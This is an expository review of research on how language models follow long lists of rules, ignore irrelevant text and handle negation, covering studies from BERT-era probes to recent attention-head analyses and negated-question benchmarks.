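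*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, mostly words to include or avoid, plus a few on things like the word count and the closing sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules it never followed them all, and no other model did so in more than 2% of essays. Neither changing the list's format nor moving it elsewhere in the prompt prevented this.

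The two results are compatible, because Arize counted the share of rules followed and Eliav counted essays with no violations. A model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, with independent errors, breaks at least one of them in 55% of its responses. Which measure matters depends on how much harm a single violation does. A report that misses one keyword in a hundred is barely worse, but a clinic's assistant that breaks one privacy rule in a hundred is a serious problem.

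Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), gave models up to ten instructions at once. With ten, GPT-4o followed each instruction 85% of the time but satisfied all ten in only 21% of its responses, according to figures collected in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026). Independent errors would give almost the same result, since 0.85 to the tenth power is 0.20. A program scored these responses. When another language model judged them instead, 66% appeared to satisfy all ten instructions.

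*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models given up to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid. The average pass rate for a single constraint was about 72% × 0.922^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of constraints. With eight constraints, this rate is 41%, and models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer. Having the model plan before writing didn't help. Letting it correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of constraints it could handle by only one or two.

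Some of this decline comes from conflicts between the rules. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that growing tension between instructions was an important reason models did worse as the number of instructions increased. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gives an example in which a rule to answer in JSON, a structured data format, made four other rules impossible to follow. Rewriting the list to group related rules and resolve conflicts helped weaker models in particular.

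Kutomanov tried to eliminate such conflicts by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. Each rule applies only where its word occurs, so the model has to find the right rule in the list, much as it does with the PARA rules. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. The PARA list has 53 rules, and a model must interpret both questions before it can tell which rule applies. The older ChatGPT may have had too many rules to follow, but replacing words is too different a task to settle this.

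The PARA rules are also conditional, because each applies only to a certain kind of question pair. Most of the later studies used rules that apply to every response, and *When Instructions Multiply* lists if/then rules among the types it left out. *AGENTIF* (2025) included them. Its instructions come from real applications in which models act as agents, and they average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely.

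## Why the rules helped with preambles and hurt with pronouns

Adding the list of rules changed average scores by only a few points, but it changed the results on some single behaviours by more than 30 points. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth) averaged each behaviour's pass rate over models and prompt types, then compared the averages with and without rules. The largest gain, 35.05 percentage points, was on identical questions that follow different irrelevant preambles. The largest loss, 37.37 points, was on questions that differ only in whether they use "he" or "she".

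The five behaviours that the rules hurt most all involved negation, antonyms or co-reference, while the five they helped most involved neutral sentiment, irrelevant preambles and comparisons whose order doesn't matter. This suggests that rules help when they set the boundaries of a task but not when they describe how language works, though the details of the experiment only partly support this.

### The test cases and their rules

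| Behaviour | Test case | Right answer | Handwritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant preamble | My pet rat eats bananas. Is it normal for animals to eat bananas? / My pet squirrel eats bananas. Is it normal …? | same | Equal questions after different examples "have the same meaning if the questions do not reference the example" |
| Relevant preamble (different injuries) | I hurt my knee. How long does this injury take to heal? / I hurt my neck. How long …? (invented example) | different | Equal questions after different examples "have different meanings if the questions reference the example" |
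| "He" against "she" | If Antonio and Tara were alone, do you think he would reject her? / … she would reject him? | different | "he" and "she" have different meanings |
| "Should" against "should not" | What are things an assistant should worry about? / … should not worry about? | different | "a verb and its negation have different meanings" |

A model that always skipped the opening sentence would pass the rat and squirrel test but fail the one on injuries. Passing both requires resolving co-reference, because "this injury" refers back to the preamble, while "animals" doesn't refer to the rat. The preamble rules therefore depend on a language skill too, but the test with the large gain doesn't require it.

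Luz de Araujo and Roth give individual scores only for the most extreme behaviours, which don't include the injuries test. The gain on irrelevant preambles may have come partly from changes that made results on that test worse.

Another rule on the list, "questions about different animals have different meanings", seems to give the wrong answer for the rat and the squirrel. Without the rules, Zephyr wrongly answered "no" to this pair. With them, it cited both this rule and the one on preambles, and correctly followed the preamble rule.

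### Removing the relevant rule

Most of the preamble gain did not come from the preamble rule. Preambles still showed the largest gain, and pronouns the largest loss, when Luz de Araujo and Roth removed the rule for that behaviour or the whole class of rules it belonged to.

Their other figures limit how much any single rule can have contributed. The most that any of the 144 behaviours gained from its own rule was 10.16 points, for the sentiment of single positive words such as "perfect". The preamble rule therefore accounts for at most 10.16 of the 35.05 points gained, and the rest of the list for at least 24.89. No behaviour lost more than 1.87 points from its own rule, so the rule on "he" and "she" accounts for at most 1.87 of the 37.37 points lost. The same reasoning applied to whole classes of rules leaves at least 27 points of each change unexplained.

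This mostly rules out vague wording as an explanation for the pronoun result. A more helpful sentence about "he" and "she" might well have raised the score, but the one on the list can't have lowered it much, because models did almost as badly without it.

Vague wording elsewhere in a list can still mislead a model. One of the reading-comprehension rules uses slashes to cover two cases, saying that when A is X and B is "very/somewhat X", A is "least/most X". In one question, Taylor was pessimistic about a project, Kevin was only mildly pessimistic, and ChatGPT had to say who was least pessimistic. It followed the wrong half of the rule and answered "Taylor" instead of "Kevin".

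### The explanations that ChatGPT wrote

Some of the prompts also asked for a rationale before the answer. Without rules, ChatGPT correctly judged that the two questions about Antonio and Tara were different. With rules and a request for a rationale, it cited rule 52, which makes the order of the questions irrelevant. This rule means only that swapping the two questions should not change the answer. ChatGPT added that the gender of the pronouns was also irrelevant, which no rule supports and rule 37 contradicts, and answered "yes".

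On the "worry" pair, ChatGPT counted the same "not" twice. It first called "worry" and "not worry" antonyms, then treated the "not" as also negating that antonym. The list has a rule that an adjective and its negated antonym mean the same, so ChatGPT answered "yes". That rule would fit "worry" and "not relax", where "relax" reverses the meaning once and "not" reverses it again, but "not worry" reverses it only once. The pair's own rule lowered its score by only 1.87 points, though this was the largest such loss, so this kind of error was either rare or just as common without the rule.

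Some rules are circular, which makes them easy to misuse. "Paraphrases preserve the question meaning" is true, but a model has to decide whether two questions are paraphrases before it can apply the rule, and that decision is the task it was given. ChatGPT cited this rule to equate "How do I start a stock market?" with "How do you get started investing in stocks?"

Luz de Araujo and Roth checked 40 of ChatGPT's rationales by hand, ten from each test suite, and judged 21 of them correct. Of the 19 flawed ones, ten applied a rule that didn't fit the case, five applied a fitting rule but reasoned wrongly from it, and one both applied the wrong rule and reasoned wrongly. The other three confused religion with nationality, copied placeholder text from the prompt, or never reached an explanation. Three of the ten rationales on duplicate questions were correct, compared with seven of ten on reading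 comprehension and seven of ten on hate speech.

Correct rationales always led to the right answer, but so did about 70% of the flawed ones. For another pair about "he" and "she", ChatGPT cited the correct rule alongside an irrelevant one about "more" and "less", claimed the pronouns were "being used in a comparative sense", and still answered "no". All the wrong answers in the sample came from faulty reasoning, and citing an irrelevant rule did not cause errors by itself.

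The Antonio and Tara rationale illustrates how a list of rules can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about why the average fell. There were only forty cases, and a written explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

Asking for rationales made the losses larger. On duplicate questions, averaged over the seven models, prompts with handwritten rules scored 2.8 points below prompts without rules when they didn't ask for a rationale, and 6.8 points below when they did. (These are the combined scores *G*, not pass rates.) But only ChatGPT and Zephyr wrote rationales, and at most half of the prompts with rules asked for one. Even if both models had dropped from 100% to zero on the pronoun test whenever they wrote a rationale, the overall average would fall by only about 14 points, so at least 23 of the 37 points need another explanation.

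### Boundaries of the task, or facts about English?

The sentiment task provides the strongest support for the boundary explanation. The ordinary dataset for that task labels every sentence "positive" or "negative", while the test suite adds a third label, "neutral". Like the definitions in the hate-speech rules, the rules on neutral words give a model information it can't work out alone. Convention also partly determines whether a preamble counts when comparing two questions.

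*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) later reported the same kind of evidence from models that reason about images. Adding an instruction to reason only from the target object's own visual attributes raised accuracy for every model on both datasets. The models also mentioned the distracting objects less often in their reasoning.

But the boundary explanation doesn't fit one of the behaviours that gained most. The rule that changing the order of a comparison preserves its meaning is a fact about language, much like the rules on negation. The explanation also attributes the gains to each rule's content, yet most of the preamble gain remained when the rule was removed. Other rules on the list may have conveyed the same general idea. Those on typos and on words like "actually", for example, are also instructions to disregard something. Perhaps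 models learned from the list that small differences between questions usually don't matter, which would help with the rat and the squirrel but hurt with "he" and "she".

The list may instead have simply made models more likely to answer "yes". The right answer is "yes" for the rat and the squirrel and "no" for Antonio and Tara, so a general shift towards "yes" would produce both extremes even if the models didn't understand the rules. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that adding text unrelated to an image changed how often models answered "yes" to questions about it. In most settings they said "yes" less often, so the direction evidently depends on the text or the task.

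Of the 53 rules for duplicate questions, 28 describe differences that change the meaning or answer, 24 describe differences that don't, and one covers both. Models that simply followed the majority would lean slightly towards "no", so the count doesn't explain a shift towards "yes". The circular rules on paraphrases might still favour "yes", since a model can cite them for almost any pair of similar questions.

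The shift towards "yes" would be easy to test. If it is real, scores should fall on injuries, where the right answer is "no", and rise on "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic", where it is "yes". If the boundary explanation is right, scores on injuries should rise. Luz de Araujo and Roth have published their code, so someone could rerun the tests and count the "yes" answers, but nobody seems to have done so.

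Interference between rules is easier to demonstrate, at least for sentiment. In one test, the speaker asks "Do I think this is an Indian airline?" and answers "Yes", which should count as neutral. ChatGPT applied the rule that "yes" affirms the sentiment of a question, and answered "positive". Including related rules without the test's own rule lowered the pass rate by 16.88 points, averaged over models and prompts. Putting the test's own rule back recovered only about 7 of those points.

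For the pronoun test, related rules account for less than 10 of the 37 points lost. If interference caused the rest, it came from rules on other subjects, like the one on question order. A general shift towards "yes" could also have caused it. It's hard to tell from the published figures which explanation is right, and both may have contributed.

### How recent models handle irrelevant text

The rat and squirrel test checks whether a model can ignore an irrelevant sentence. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematics. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems and found that even one could substantially lower a model's accuracy, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025). *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of irrelevant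 facts, and faster when the problem needs more steps.

Newer models look much more robust on average, but the average is misleading. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm", before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, mostly with reasoning switched off, and had each model answer each question 20 times with the pseudo-words and 20 times without.

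For each question, they calculated the change in accuracy. Instability is the average size of these changes, ignoring their direction. If a model goes from 50% to 90% on one question and from 90% to 50% on another, its average accuracy is unchanged, but its instability is 40 points. They also measured the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Chance alone would make both measures positive, so they estimated the contribution of chance by resampling the answers given without pseudo-words, and subtracted it.

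These are four of the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects:

| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Fall on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

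The pseudo-words can change answers to even very simple questions. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without them, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then corrected itself to 20. With them, it stayed with 19. Asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it wrongly chose Z without the pseudo-words and correctly chose E after them. Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a noticeable effect.

The rule list probably did not act mainly as clutter of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found that the affected questions differ from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro. Such changes should largely cancel out over seven models, but scores on the pronoun test fell by 37 points on average. The test's cases all share one sentence frame, so a model that fails on one may fail on all of them, but it would still be a coincidence for several models to fail on the same frame.

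Even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut the fall on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. At GPT-5.4's high setting, calculation errors mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Those are the errors that matter most when a prompt contains a list of rules.

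Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad-level maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell less, from 82.8% to 80.3%.

Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of a related model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it typically labelled the Shakespeare irrelevant and moved on. They then took reasoning written after Shakespeare, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare still in the prompt, the model finished reasoning within those 64 tokens 46% of the time. With the Shakespeare removed, it did so 21% of the time and more often wrote words like "wait" and "maybe", which tend to begin a further check.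 A rule to ignore irrelevant text may therefore do little, because the text still affected the model after the model had labelled it irrelevant. The researchers also found that changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five small base models. In their main example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, which makes it about a third as probable relative to any word whose logit stays the same. Putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin." in front instead raises the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8.

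Part of the effect comes from a few attention heads. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier words, and some of it goes to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then add more content related to computers and less from the question. The score for "Berlin" falls mainly because they add less from the question, and the content about computers hardly lowers it directly.

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text at the point where the model predicts its answer. Across four other tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text, and the models could still use most of the helpful text. But a person or another program has to mark which text to block, because the method doesn't detect whether a preamble is about a pet rat or the injury in question.

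## Completing negated sentences such as "A robin is not a ..."

When a model misjudges a pair of questions under a list of 53 rules, it is hard to tell whether a "not" had no effect or something else outweighed its effect. Sentence completion makes this easier to check, because the test is one short sentence and a researcher can see the probability the model gives each ending. The model should complete "A robin is a ..." with "bird", and "A robin is not a ..." with almost anything else.

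Experiments from 2026 on small models suggest that "not" nearly always moves the model's probabilities in the right direction, but a familiar association between words often outweighs it. Earlier results had suggested that "not" hardly affected models.

### A test first used on people

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people read sentences a piece at a time and judged whether each was true. Roughly 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last noun appeared, the voltage was more negative for false sentences without "not", such as "A sparrow is a vehicle", and for true sentences with "not", such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". The signal therefore depended on whether the two nouns belonged together, not on whether the sentence was true. The researchers concluded that people first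 understand the statement without the "not" and only then take the "not" into account.

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used these sentences to test BERT, which in its basic form predicts a hidden word. The test put each of 18 subjects, such as "robin" and "hammer", in one sentence with "not" and one without, and compared the probability of a matching noun ("bird") with that of a mismatched one ("tree"). Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every sentence without "not" but in none of the sentences with it, where random guessing would have been right about half the time.

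BERT did respond to other small words. After "A hammer is an", the larger version's top suggestions were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive", all of which fit "an". A plausible reason is that "an" rules out most of the vocabulary, so a model that learns by predicting words gains a lot from using it, whereas "not" leaves nearly every word possible. Ettinger suggests that training on prediction may not equip a model to learn what "not" means.

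The choice of sentences also matters, even for people. Hardly anyone has a reason to say that a robin is not a tree. *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) compared trivial denials like this with more natural ones. With natural denials, people's brain responses did depend on whether the sentence was true. "Safe" produced a stronger response in the false sentence "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe" than "dangerous" did in the true version. With trivial denials such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", true and false endings produced similar responses.

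Ettinger gave BERT 16 of their sentences. On natural denials such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", the smaller BERT preferred the true ending 87.5% of the time and the larger one always did. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ...", both again scored 0%. Each percentage seems to be based on only eight sentences. Ettinger thinks the models did better on the natural sentences probably because similar statements are common in the training text, rather than because of naturalness itself.

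### Is negation too rare in the training text?

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They added a negation to 42,867 factual statements and gave both versions to five models. The larger BERT found "fly" slightly more probable after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". In one group of about 20,000 statements, adding "not" left its top answer unchanged 45% of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%.

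Some of these sentences are odd to ask a model to complete. "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of ..." doesn't indicate any particular city, and the model had no way to decline to answer. BERT answered "Moscow", where he was born. BERT did better in a few cases. After "The capital of X is not", its top suggestions were words like "listed" and "known" instead of city names.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models do badly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in the training text, and Truong and colleagues later suggested the same. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training a BERT model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of both. The sentences had the form "x is good" or "x is not bad", with 200 subjects and ten pairs of antonyms. For 30% of the subjects, they left out either the positive or the negated sentences. The model could in principle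 have worked out the missing ones, since anything that "is good" also "is not bad".

The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of those missing from the text, so balancing the text didn't solve the problem. But the model did just as badly on missing positive sentences as on missing negative ones. The experiment therefore shows that the model generalised poorly from a small artificial language, and provides little evidence about "not" in particular.

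When Kassner and Schütze instead trained BERT to label these sentences true or false, it got every new sentence right. The false sentences were true ones with a "not" added or removed, so the model couldn't label them correctly without taking the word into account. That suggests the training task matters at least as much as how often "not" appears.

### Does context help?

*Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) argued that models might fail on isolated sentences because they can't tell what situation the sentence belongs to. For example, a person could sensibly say "Birds cannot fly" while pointing at some ostriches. The paper's own test included the situation in the text: "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ..." The first sentence rules out "draw", so the model doesn't need to know anything about birds or robins.

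The test was harder because it used verbs that each model was already inclined to predict for that person. Even so, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on Wikipedia sentences repeated the excluded verb only about 8% of the time, versus about 52% in comparable positive texts, where repeating the verb is fine. The paper takes this as clear evidence that the model was sensitive to negation.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found two flaws in this comparison. First, the positive and negative texts differed in more than the "not". Jessica "doesn't like to" draw in the negative text but "tries to" draw "as often as possible" in the positive one, and some texts also contained hints such as "However" or "So". Second, if a model doesn't repeat the verb in the positive text, its failure to repeat it in the negative text doesn't show that it understood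 the "not".

Their stricter test starts with texts where the model does repeat the verb, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ..." It then makes one small change and measures how often the model's top answer is no longer that verb.

| Change to the text | What the model should do | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to smoke" | drop the verb | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
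| "isn't happy to" | drop the verb | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Both of these | keep the verb | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very happy to" | keep the verb | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

Adding "very" changed BERT-base's answer far more often than adding "not" did. "Very" also affected BERT-large almost as much as "isn't" did, so its results are less good than they first appear. Only RoBERTa-large roughly matched expectations, and it still gave the verb the negation ruled out in 17% of cases with one negation and 35% with the other. So the models show some ability to handle negation when given context, but this is mainly true of the strongest of the four.

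### Larger models and instruction tuning

The models in these tests have at most a few hundred million parameters. Truong and colleagues tested whether larger models do better, using 3,360 negated statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", each with a list of wrong endings ("drug", "painkiller" and so on). To score errors, they added up the probabilities a model gave to its top few words and calculated the share that went to words on the list. If the top two words are "drug" at 30% and "fruit" at 10%, the score is 0.75.

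In one family of models, ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, errors increased with size. The largest of these, GPT-J, had an error score of 0.083, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.172. But small models may make fewer errors partly because they have learned fewer facts. A model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to call it one, with or without a "not". Truong and colleagues make the related point that larger models memorise more of their training text.

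Instruction tuning had mixed effects. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did slightly worse at completing sentences, with a score of 0.195. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 27% to 64% on a set with three possible answers and from 53% to 77% on a set with two. On a third set, about statements like "The man does not own a dog", accuracy fell from 54% to 47%.

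Truong and colleagues tried to help the models by putting the positive statement first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ...", so that the contrast would be obvious. Instead, errors rose sharply, because the models tended to repeat what they had just read. The researchers also tried some of their harder examples on ChatGPT, which did well, and they warn that their main findings may not hold for newer models.

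### Sensitive to "not" but still wrong

A model can respond to the "not" and still choose the wrong ending, so Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity separately. Both depend on Δ, which for the amphibian prompts is the logit of "dog" minus that of "frog". Positive accuracy is the share of plain prompts with Δ below zero, and negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts with Δ above zero. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which the negation raises Δ.

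The 648 pairs come from 162 questions, each worded four ways, on topics such as animals, cities and operating systems. All ask for an X that is not Y, using an explicit word such as "not" or "cannot", so the results don't cover prefixes like "un-" or words like "seldom". Zhou and colleagues chose small base models to study what pretraining alone produces.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity |
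|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The models can't have been guessing, even though their negative accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Guessing would have moved Δ in the right direction in only about half of the pairs, but Δ moved that way in at least 95% of them. The result also doesn't depend much on the choice of "frog" and "dog". When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several suitable answers on each side, negative accuracy was 53 to 64% and sensitivity was at least 97%.

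### Attention heads that favour the familiar answer

A model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads and MLP neurons, and the final logits are roughly the sum of what all the layers contribute. A model can therefore be sensitive to the negation and still be wrong, if one part handles the negation while another still raises the logit of the familiar answer. The invented numbers below illustrate this for "dog" and "frog".

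| Contribution to Δ | Plain prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | −3 | +2 |
| Later attention heads | −3 | −3 |
| Total | −6 (frog, right) | −1 (frog, wrong) |
| Total without the later heads | −3 (frog, right) | +2 (dog, right) |

The earlier layers respond correctly to the "not", and the total rises from −6 to −1. But the later heads link "amphibian" to "frog" with or without the "not", which is enough to keep "frog" ahead. Zhou and colleagues call heads that do this shortcut attention heads.

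To test the idea, they restricted attention in the later layers so that each head could attend only to the current token and the first token of the prompt, a marker with no content of its own. The heads could then no longer bring in information from words like "amphibian". This is a fairly small change, because at the end of these prompts the models already put 64 to 80% of their attention on those two tokens.

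They tried every possible starting layer and switched off attention from there to the end. With the best starting layer for each model, negative accuracy rose:

| Model | Negative accuracy before | Negative accuracy after | Attention off from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | layer 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | layer 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | layer 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | layer 27 of 42 |
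| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | layer 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | layer 21 of 32 |

Accuracy on the plain prompts stayed close to its original level, as in the invented example. So the later heads added little to the plain answers but made the negated ones less accurate.

The improvement is large enough to support the diagnosis, but about a third of the negated answers were still wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten of the plain ones. Shortcut heads therefore can't explain all the errors, unless some of them sit in earlier layers that the models need. The reported gains of 8 to 21 points may also be slightly too high, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the result, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the gains.

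The intervention is also not a practical repair. It disables every head in the chosen layers, both helpful and harmful, and other tasks presumably depend on those heads. Zhou and colleagues measured its effect only on these prompts.

A narrower experiment on Llama-3.1 separated the two mechanisms more clearly. Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Negative accuracy fell sharply when those layers were around layer 14 and rose when they were around layer 17. Switching off attention in much later layers made little difference. So the heads that help with negation and those that hinder it are only a few layers apart.

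The shortcut seems to form early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of pretraining. Negative accuracy first dropped steeply, then recovered and levelled off. A model that has learned nothing would guess, so the drop suggests that OLMo-2 was learning to prefer the familiar answer. Yet it was already sensitive to negation early on. These results fit the idea that a model learns common associations first and is slower to learn when "not" should override them, but they don't show that the rarity of "not" is the reason.

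The competition between the two mechanisms could also explain why the earlier tests disagreed. Models learn a much stronger association between "robin" and "bird" from the training text than between a printer named Jessica and drawing, so a "not" of the same strength might override the second association but not the first. This competition might also explain why larger models made more errors in Truong and colleagues' test, if they had learned the associations more thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues' models are all about the same size, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

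This means a written rule's reliability may depend on what it forbids. A model might follow a "not" when the forbidden response is one of many likely ones, but fail when that response is the obvious thing to write. A developer who tests a rule only on easy cases would then overestimate how well it works.

### Suppression or construction?

The part of the model that handles negation correctly could work by suppression or by construction. In suppression, the model makes animals in general more likely as answers, then makes amphibians less likely. In construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation, something like "mammal or bird", and uses that to make suitable answers more likely.

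Suppose "frog" has a logit of 8 and "dog" has 6. Suppression might lower "frog" to 5, while construction might raise "dog" to 9. The model answers "dog" either way, so researchers have to examine its internal computation to find out which happened.

Zhou and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1 and Mistral and traced the negation through three stages:

1. In the early layers, attention heads carry the "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4 of Llama-3.1, a simple classifier could look at the model's internal activity there and tell almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated.
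2. In the middle layers, other heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Activation patching confirmed that these heads matter, since it often changed a correct answer to a wrong one.
3. After that, MLP neurons raise the logits of particular words that fit.

The middle heads are the best place to distinguish suppression from construction. Zhou and colleagues converted the output of each layer's heads directly into word scores, which show the words that the heads push up and down the most. There were signs of construction, as the heads pushed up "solid" for "not" a gas, "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. There were also signs of suppression, as the heads pushed down "Europeans" and "european" when the prompt excluded Europe.

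To count such cases, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the lists of words. It found words related to the negated idea among those pushed up in more than 80% of examples, and words related to the original idea among those pushed down in just over 30%. In Llama-3.1, both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14, the layer where switching off attention did the most damage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction.

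The evidence that both occur is stronger than the evidence about which matters more. An example counted towards construction if even one suitable word appeared among the top ten in any of nine layers. Many more words fit "not an amphibian" than fit "amphibian", so it was easier for an example to count towards construction. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b were also lenient, allowing "Remaining" to count as a sign of "not biodegradable" because such material doesn't decompose.

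The MLP neurons gave similar but weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that splits the neurons' combined output into parts that are easier to interpret. For operating systems that are not open source, one part pushed up "Windows" and ".exe". They checked about 20 prompts by hand and found readable parts like this for eight of them. The words that these parts pushed down mostly made no sense, which again favours construction.

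Other researchers give suppression a larger role. Earlier studies found attention heads that lower the probability of the words they attend to. Yoon and colleagues, who studied negated questions, describe a mechanism that weakens the original answer while promoting a favoured alternative.

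## Answering negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

A model completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" can use the word "amphibian" in the prompt to avoid answering "frog". "What is not the capital of Spain?" provides less help because it doesn't mention Madrid. The model has to recall that Madrid is the capital, reject it, and name another city.

Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on negated questions. When a model could answer the original question, it often gave the same answer to the negated one, though its answer was nearly always the right kind of thing.

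### Where the questions came from

The questions come from six existing test sets. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the world, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over supplied documents about invented people, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ...", instead of questions.

A program negated each prompt in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the eight models tested, then checked whether each negated version was grammatical and unambiguous, and whether the negation applied to the whole statement (its scope). It rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs of original and negated prompts, leaving 105,048. Most rejections were for scope, and most of those involved "never", because "What is never the capital of India?" adds a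 claim about time. Three of the researchers checked 240 pairs, and their majority verdict on scope matched GPT-5.6 Luna's 85% of the time.

### Three measures, applied in order

1. Original accuracy is the share of plain questions that the model answers correctly.
2. The answer change rate is the share of those correct cases in which the model gives a different answer to the negated question.
3. The category preservation rate is the share of the changed answers that are the right kind of thing, such as a city.

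| Model | Original accuracy | Answer change rate | Category preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

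At its average rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would answer 543 of 1,000 plain questions correctly. If those 543 were then negated, it would repeat its answer to 216 and change its answer to 327, and 312 of the new answers would be the right kind of thing.

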